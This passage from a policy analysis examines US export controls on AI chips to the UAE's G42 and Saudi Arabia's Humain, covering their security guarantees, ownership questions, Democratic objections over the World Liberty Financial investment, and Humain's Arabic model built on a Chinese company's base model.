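Ending the licences also removed the obvious place for such conditions. Just Security argues that the limits on remote access by Chinese customers were in export licences "that no longer apply", and that Washington now has less visibility and legal authority to protect model weights. It found no new Emirati security commitments in exchange. Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, called the UAE "a back door for China", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

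The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since partly closed that gap by requiring a licence to serve large Chinese customers. It does not cover Huawei equipment or stolen model weights. On those, Washington's best leverage is probably the April deadline, because BIS can let G42's approval lapse without proving that the company broke a promise.

### Selling G42 to Americans

Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. In September 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to create a new entity in the United States. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. G42 had not announced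 a sale by early December.

A majority owner could replace the management and open the company's records to American officials, while a new company registered in Delaware might leave Sheikh Tahnoon's group in charge. American investment alone has evidently not satisfied Washington, since Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already hold shares in G42.

BIS can change its list of approved entities regardless of who owns them, and its end-use restrictions apply to American companies too. TNW's argument that American ownership is the only arrangement G42 would not have to renew therefore seems too strong.

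### Sovereignty under American supervision

G42's executives present the conditions as a partnership between equals. When the company announced Stargate UAE, Xiao called it "a bridge - rooted in trust and ambition", according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). In a G42 statement in November 2025, he promised "symmetry", meaning the company would match in the United States whatever it built at home. The investment may be symmetrical, but American officials would monitor chips in Abu Dhabi, and nobody has proposed that Emirati officials monitor the data centres the UAE pays for in Texas or New York. Xiao again stressed trust and long-term investment when he appeared with the White House AI adviser David Sacks at Davos in January 2026 (G42, 2026).

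Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, puts more emphasis on verification. In June 2026 he told an audience in Washington that the aim was a "verified and viable trusted control regime". After the July rule, he argued that the change would strengthen AI security and disputed "inaccurate" commentary about it (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Inspection is partly a selling point for Core42, since G42 hopes other American partners will copy its system.

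Emirati officials put more emphasis on the state's choice. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said of American technology. "We made a choice." In 2025 he compared the chip safeguards to those the UAE already accepts on American weapons and civilian nuclear power. The comparison supports his case that a sovereign state can accept foreign controls in exchange for technology it wants. But the nuclear cooperation rests on a formal 2009 agreement, while officials have only summarised the chip terms.

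Some senior UAE officials have an interest in G42 when they vouch for it. Sheikh Tahnoon is both national security adviser and G42's chairman. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who welcomed the November approval as secretary general of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, also runs Mubadala, a state fund that has invested in G42.

G42 promotes its own view of sovereignty to other governments. In January 2026 it introduced "Digital Embassies", agreements between governments under which a country's laws would still govern its data on machines abroad. On this view, sovereignty depends more on legal authority over the data than on who made the machines or where they are. A Core42 executive similarly describes the Regulated Technology Environment as a "sovereign wrapper" around public clouds such as Microsoft's, according to circuit.news' *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and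 global regulation*.

If sovereignty means authority over data, the UAE can remain sovereign while using American chips and even letting Americans count them. Close monitoring is harder to reconcile with that definition, because a system that showed American officials which jobs each Emirati ministry was running would reveal information that a sovereign cloud is supposed to keep from foreign governments.

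American ownership would cause a sharper conflict. According to Semafor, G42's security work is partly a response to the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that can compel American technology companies to hand over customer data held abroad. If G42 became an American company, it would presumably be subject to that law, and its customers would have to rely on encryption to keep their data private.

### The World Liberty Financial objection

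Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objects to both the security risk and how the UAE obtained its access. The committee Democrats' report, *American National Security for Sale*, draws largely on press investigations. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an entity associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, at least $31 million. Xiao later joined World Liberty's board, as did G42's general counsel.

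The report lists ten policy actions that then benefited the UAE, including the 35,000 chips, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. It also objects that G42's role in designing the new assurance system lets the company shape standards to suit its own chip purchases.

Helberg answered similar questions at the February hearing. He said the accusation assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, which was "totally not true because we want to export AI chips". He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42's earlier ties to China had been cut, after "very thorough due diligence". Emirati replies have mostly concerned security. Speaking to Bloomberg in July, Thani Al Zeyoudi, the foreign trade minister, dismissed the argument that Gulf chip exports open a route to China.

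Helberg's answer deals only with whether the UAE would have received chips at all. The investment could still have affected how many it received, when and on what terms. The Democrats' evidence is mainly a sequence of events, some of which fit their theory poorly. Ending the diffusion rule helped dozens of countries that had bought no stake in World Liberty Financial, and nine months after the investment the Commerce Department was still excluding G42 from its chip approvals. The report's list ends in February 2026, before the rule that gave G42 licence-free access.

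## Humain's guarantees and Saudi Arabia's continuing Chinese partnerships

Saudi Arabia's Humain had less to give up than G42. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund (PIF) launched it in May 2025, the month BIS warned companies worldwide about Huawei's AI chips, so it had no long relationship of its own with Huawei to end. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has since said publicly that Humain will not buy from Huawei or provide Chinese developers with the computing power to train their most advanced models. Humain does offer Chinese models to its customers, however, and in September 2026 it announced an Arabic model that a Chinese company had made for it.

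### What Amin promised

In August 2025 Amin told Bloomberg that Humain had started building data centres in Riyadh and Dammam and had local regulatory approval to buy Nvidia chips. It did not yet have American approval, and Nvidia needs a licence from BIS regardless of Saudi approval. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) quotes Amin describing the remaining steps as "formalities that we are going to start going through very, very soon". Babu's *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* reports that each site was to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts.

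At an investment conference in Riyadh in late October, Amin said he was confident of US approval because Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one not to buy equipment from Huawei, as Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reported. "In our case, I will never do that," he said. Three weeks later he was travelling to the White House to help make the case for the chips, according to Bloomberg's *MBS’s Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to Import US Chips* (2025). The Commerce Department approved them on 19 November.

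The other guarantee became public in September 2026. *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (Martin, 2026) reported that Humain's deal with the US government rules out training Chinese frontier models (the most capable ones) on its computers. Humain may still run finished Chinese models to answer users' requests (inference).

The Huawei promise is broader than the BIS guidance because it covers all Huawei equipment, not only AI chips. But it applies to only one supplier, so taken literally it would allow Humain to buy servers from another Chinese company. It also covers only purchases. According to Semafor, Humain already had working data centres in August 2025, three months after its launch, so it presumably took some over from older organisations. If so, it could keep any Huawei equipment that came with them.

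Amin was once a vice-president at Huawei Carrier Solutions, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin*. That job is not evidence of what Humain buys, and he has since held senior posts at Rakuten in Japan and at Aramco Digital, part of the Saudi state oil company.

Any other promises Humain made to American officials about diversion, model weights or inspections have not been published. Less is publicly known about its commitments than about those of G42, which has at least described its Regulated Technology Environment.

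### Announced, authorised and installed

Humain has announced chip deals much faster than Washington has approved chips. Only one of the main figures for its Nvidia chips comes from the US government.

| Date | Nvidia chips | Status | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 18,000 | Announced | First phase of a five-year plan for several hundred thousand |
| November 2025 | Up to 600,000 | Announced | Three years of deployments in Saudi Arabia and the United States |
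| November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 | Authorised | Exports to Humain |
| October 2026 | About 27,000 | Announced | Up to 84 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, in phases |

NVIDIA announced the first 18,000 chips as a single supercomputer built from GB300s. The 35,000 chips authorised in November would cover it almost twice over, but they are only about 6 per cent of the 600,000 that Humain announced the same day. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* explains that the larger plan includes data centres in the United States. Chips that stay there need no export licence, so Humain needs licences for fewer than 600,000.

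Humain also announced two large projects with American customers that week. Fortune (2025) reported a plan with Amazon to put 150,000 Nvidia chips in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh, and a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If 35,000 chips fill 100 megawatts, the xAI site alone would need

(500 ÷ 100) × 35,000 = 175,000,

or five times Humain's authorisation. Humain may not have to buy them all, though. Amin says that when it builds a data centre to order for a large cloud company, the customer purchases the chips. The customer would then presumably need its own licence, as American companies operating in the UAE did in 2025.

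The October 2026 expansion raises the same question. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the first phase was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the 27,000 chips are in addition to the first 18,000, the total is 45,000, and either Humain or its customer would need permission beyond the 2025 allowance.

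Humain's other American suppliers have mostly announced the size of their deals in dollars or megawatts, not numbers of chips. AMD agreed to a $10 billion collaboration in May 2025. Kruppa's *Saudi Arabia, Looking Homeward in AI Buildout, Taps Cisco and AMD* reports that AMD later joined Cisco, the network equipment maker, in investing in a Humain cloud project. Humain aims to deploy 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's inference hardware, starting in 2026, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm on the deal. In August 2026, Humain and AMD launched "AI in a Box", a ready-made computing system for Saudi businesses (Arab News, *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access*, 2026).

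There is less evidence of working machines. By August 2025 Humain was running an inference centre on chips from Groq, a US company, with users in more than 130 countries. Its first Nvidia shipment arrived, apparently in late 2025, and Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs* describes staff hurrying to bring the chips online before the new year. If that date is right, Humain received its chips several months before G42 did.

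There appears to be no public count of the Nvidia chips Humain now has in service. Amin said in September 2026 that the company's entire capacity "is sold before it's deployed", which indicates demand but not how much is running. According to official Saudi data, the kingdom had 467 megawatts of data-centre capacity in early 2026, but that includes every operator.

### The US-Saudi agreement of November 2025

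The Commerce Department's approval came a day after President Trump hosted Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs Humain, at the White House. The two governments reached a memorandum of understanding on AI during the visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes it as one of a series of agreements building on $600 billion in Saudi investment commitments made in May.

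Public descriptions of the US-Saudi AI agreement's security terms amount to a few phrases. Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia gets access to American systems with the assurance that they are protected from use by adversaries. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, uses the phrase "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", which read literally would include Saudi influence. A joint statement by Foreign Minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, reported in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, describes a partnership to "deepen shared security commitments". None of these phrases mentions Huawei or China. When Kelley asked for more details, the White House replied that none were available.

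The Saudi communications ministry said the partnership aims to provide advanced processors and build data centres across the kingdom, according to Gad (2025), in *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership*. Amin says the agreement gives Humain access to all the chips it needs. "I don't see any obstacles," he told Semafor in September 2026.

He may be right about American goodwill, but a memorandum does not replace an export licence. BIS would have to change its regulations to exempt Saudi buyers from licensing, as it did for approved entities in the UAE in July 2026. BIS gave mainly military reasons for that change, so the UAE exemption does not show that BIS found Humain's security worse than G42's.

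Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, thinks that Humain is preparing for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington" and that outside investors would help it get ready (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*). Humain also has a financial reason to seek them, because the PIF wants its companies to rely less on state money and Humain's plan for 3 gigawatts of data centres would cost more than $30 billion.

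Amin wants third parties to provide 70 per cent of Humain's financing, but this would not necessarily make the company more American, because some of the money is debt, which leaves control with the PIF and Aramco. He also hopes to list Humain in Riyadh and New York by 2029, although Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) notes that the company has not set a definitive timetable. A listing would bring audited accounts, which might help American officials more than a minority shareholder would.

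### Chinese suppliers outside Humain

Amin limited his Huawei promise to "our case", and he had no authority to promise more, because Saudi ministries, telecoms operators and Aramco choose their own suppliers. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in September 2023 and sells computing to Saudi customers from its own infrastructure there. Alibaba had entered the market a year earlier through a joint venture that included stc, the country's largest telecoms operator. Humain's guarantee does not affect either arrangement, and both predate the company.

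Aramco matters more because it controls Humain together with the PIF. Aramco executives said publicly in 2025 that the company was using AI models from China's DeepSeek. That does not breach a promise about Humain's hardware or about training, but it shows that a pledge by one state company does little to restrict another, even its own shareholder.

As in the UAE, American officials might worry about the telecoms operator that connects Humain's data centres, because it may use Huawei equipment. Encryption reduces the risk of eavesdropping, though the operator could still see when data moves and how much.

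### An Arabic model from MiniMax

On 3 September 2026 Humain announced humain-m3, an Arabic language model based on M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it, according to the announcement carried by GDN Online, in a deal between the companies rather than between governments. The model has 428 billion parameters, and its developers trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. Humain reported that humain-m3 had the highest average score among the leading models it tested on seven Arabic benchmarks.

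Customers use the model through Humain's own platform, Humain Node. The model probably runs in Saudi Arabia, since Amin says Humain offers Chinese open models from its data centres there. Humain planned to publish the weights in October, after safety training, under MiniMax's licence. MiniMax, a Chinese company, would therefore still set the terms of use for a Saudi state company's flagship Arabic model.

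Whether the project fits Humain's second guarantee depends on where the training took place, which the announcement does not disclose. Semafor published that guarantee on the same day, paraphrasing it as a commitment not to allow Chinese frontier models to be trained on Humain's computers. Amin's own words were narrower. He said Humain "is not furnishing a training cluster to Chinese frontier labs" and offers them only inference.

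Humain kept the promise in both versions if MiniMax trained the model on its own machines, as the word "delivered" suggests, but broke it in both if MiniMax used Humain's chips, unless the promise exempts work that Humain commissions. If Humain's own engineers did part of the Arabic or safety training in Saudi Arabia, Amin's wording would allow it, because no Chinese lab would have received a training cluster. The broader version might not, because the model is Chinese in origin.

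The Huawei guarantee covers equipment, so it does not apply to the model. Running the model for Saudi customers does not trigger the remote-access rule of November 2026 either, because that rule depends on who receives the computing. The rule does not use Amin's distinction between training and inference. Humain would need a licence to rent a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing, even if that company only ran finished models.

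In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, Liu (2026) reported that Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that M3 had "directly become the foundational model" for a foreign country's own development. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) described the deal as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships.

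### "A Switzerland for open models"

Amin does not think Humain has to choose between American and Chinese models. He told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that he wants it to be a marketplace: "think of it as a Switzerland for open models." The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so Humain can keep a copy and run it without the developer's continuing permission. Humain's partners include MiniMax, Reflection AI in the United States and Mistral in France.

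Amin bases his case for sovereignty on those copies. When the interviewer asked about the United States recently cutting off foreign access to some models temporarily, he replied that Humain could not yet build its own frontier model. It had trained Allam, its Arabic model, on about 4,000 chips, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands. In the short term, he said, "my open-weight models are the strategy to guarantee sovereignty."

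A year earlier, when Humain began hosting OpenAI's open models in Saudi Arabia, he had stressed that the service followed the country's regulations and data laws. "This is what AI sovereignty looks like," he said in Humain's announcement, which also called Saudi Arabia an AI corridor "between East and West".

The argument works for models, because Humain could keep running its copy of one even if Washington or Beijing withdrew it. It works much less well for chips, which wear out and become obsolete, and Humain has promised not to buy replacements from Huawei. Humain can stay neutral about whose models it offers only as long as the United States keeps licensing the processors that run them.

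Saudi ministers speak less about neutrality. Prince Faisal and Rubio called the AI partnership a "historic step", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*. Abdullah Alswaha, the communications and technology minister, met David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, at the White House to discuss strengthening both countries' global leadership in AI, according to Alswaha's ministry, MCIT. This suggests that the government would rather present itself to Washington as an ally than as neutral, though it does not contradict Amin, who has Chinese models to sell.

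### The American objection

In a May 2025 letter, eight Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, asked the administration to reconsider its Gulf deals. They argued that the agreements lacked guardrails against diversion to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis* (2025). They also called the deals "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions", as The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States* reported. Schumer was still raising the issue in November 2026, when he urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills.

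The senators wrote before Humain gave its guarantees, and there is no public evidence that its chips have gone to China. The MiniMax deal suggests a different objection. American chips in Saudi Arabia can help a Chinese developer win customers and influence across the Arabic-speaking world, and Humain can allow this without breaking any guarantee that Amin has made public.

Sacks had dismissed the original worry at an investment forum in Riyadh, saying there was no such risk with a "friend like Saudi Arabia", according to EnterpriseAM's *US steers Saudi AI toward American tech, away from Beijing*. By the same account, the administration's main aim was to keep buyers away from Chinese chips. By that standard, even humain-m3 is a partial success if it runs on American hardware. This is less reassuring to anyone who thinks the contest is about whose models people use.

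Amin told Semafor that offering Chinese models for inference "is all acceptable under the framework with the US", and described Humain's relationship with the American export control authorities as "phenomenal". He may well be right, since Humain would take a large risk by advertising a Chinese model that its chip licences prohibited. But the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check what it allows.
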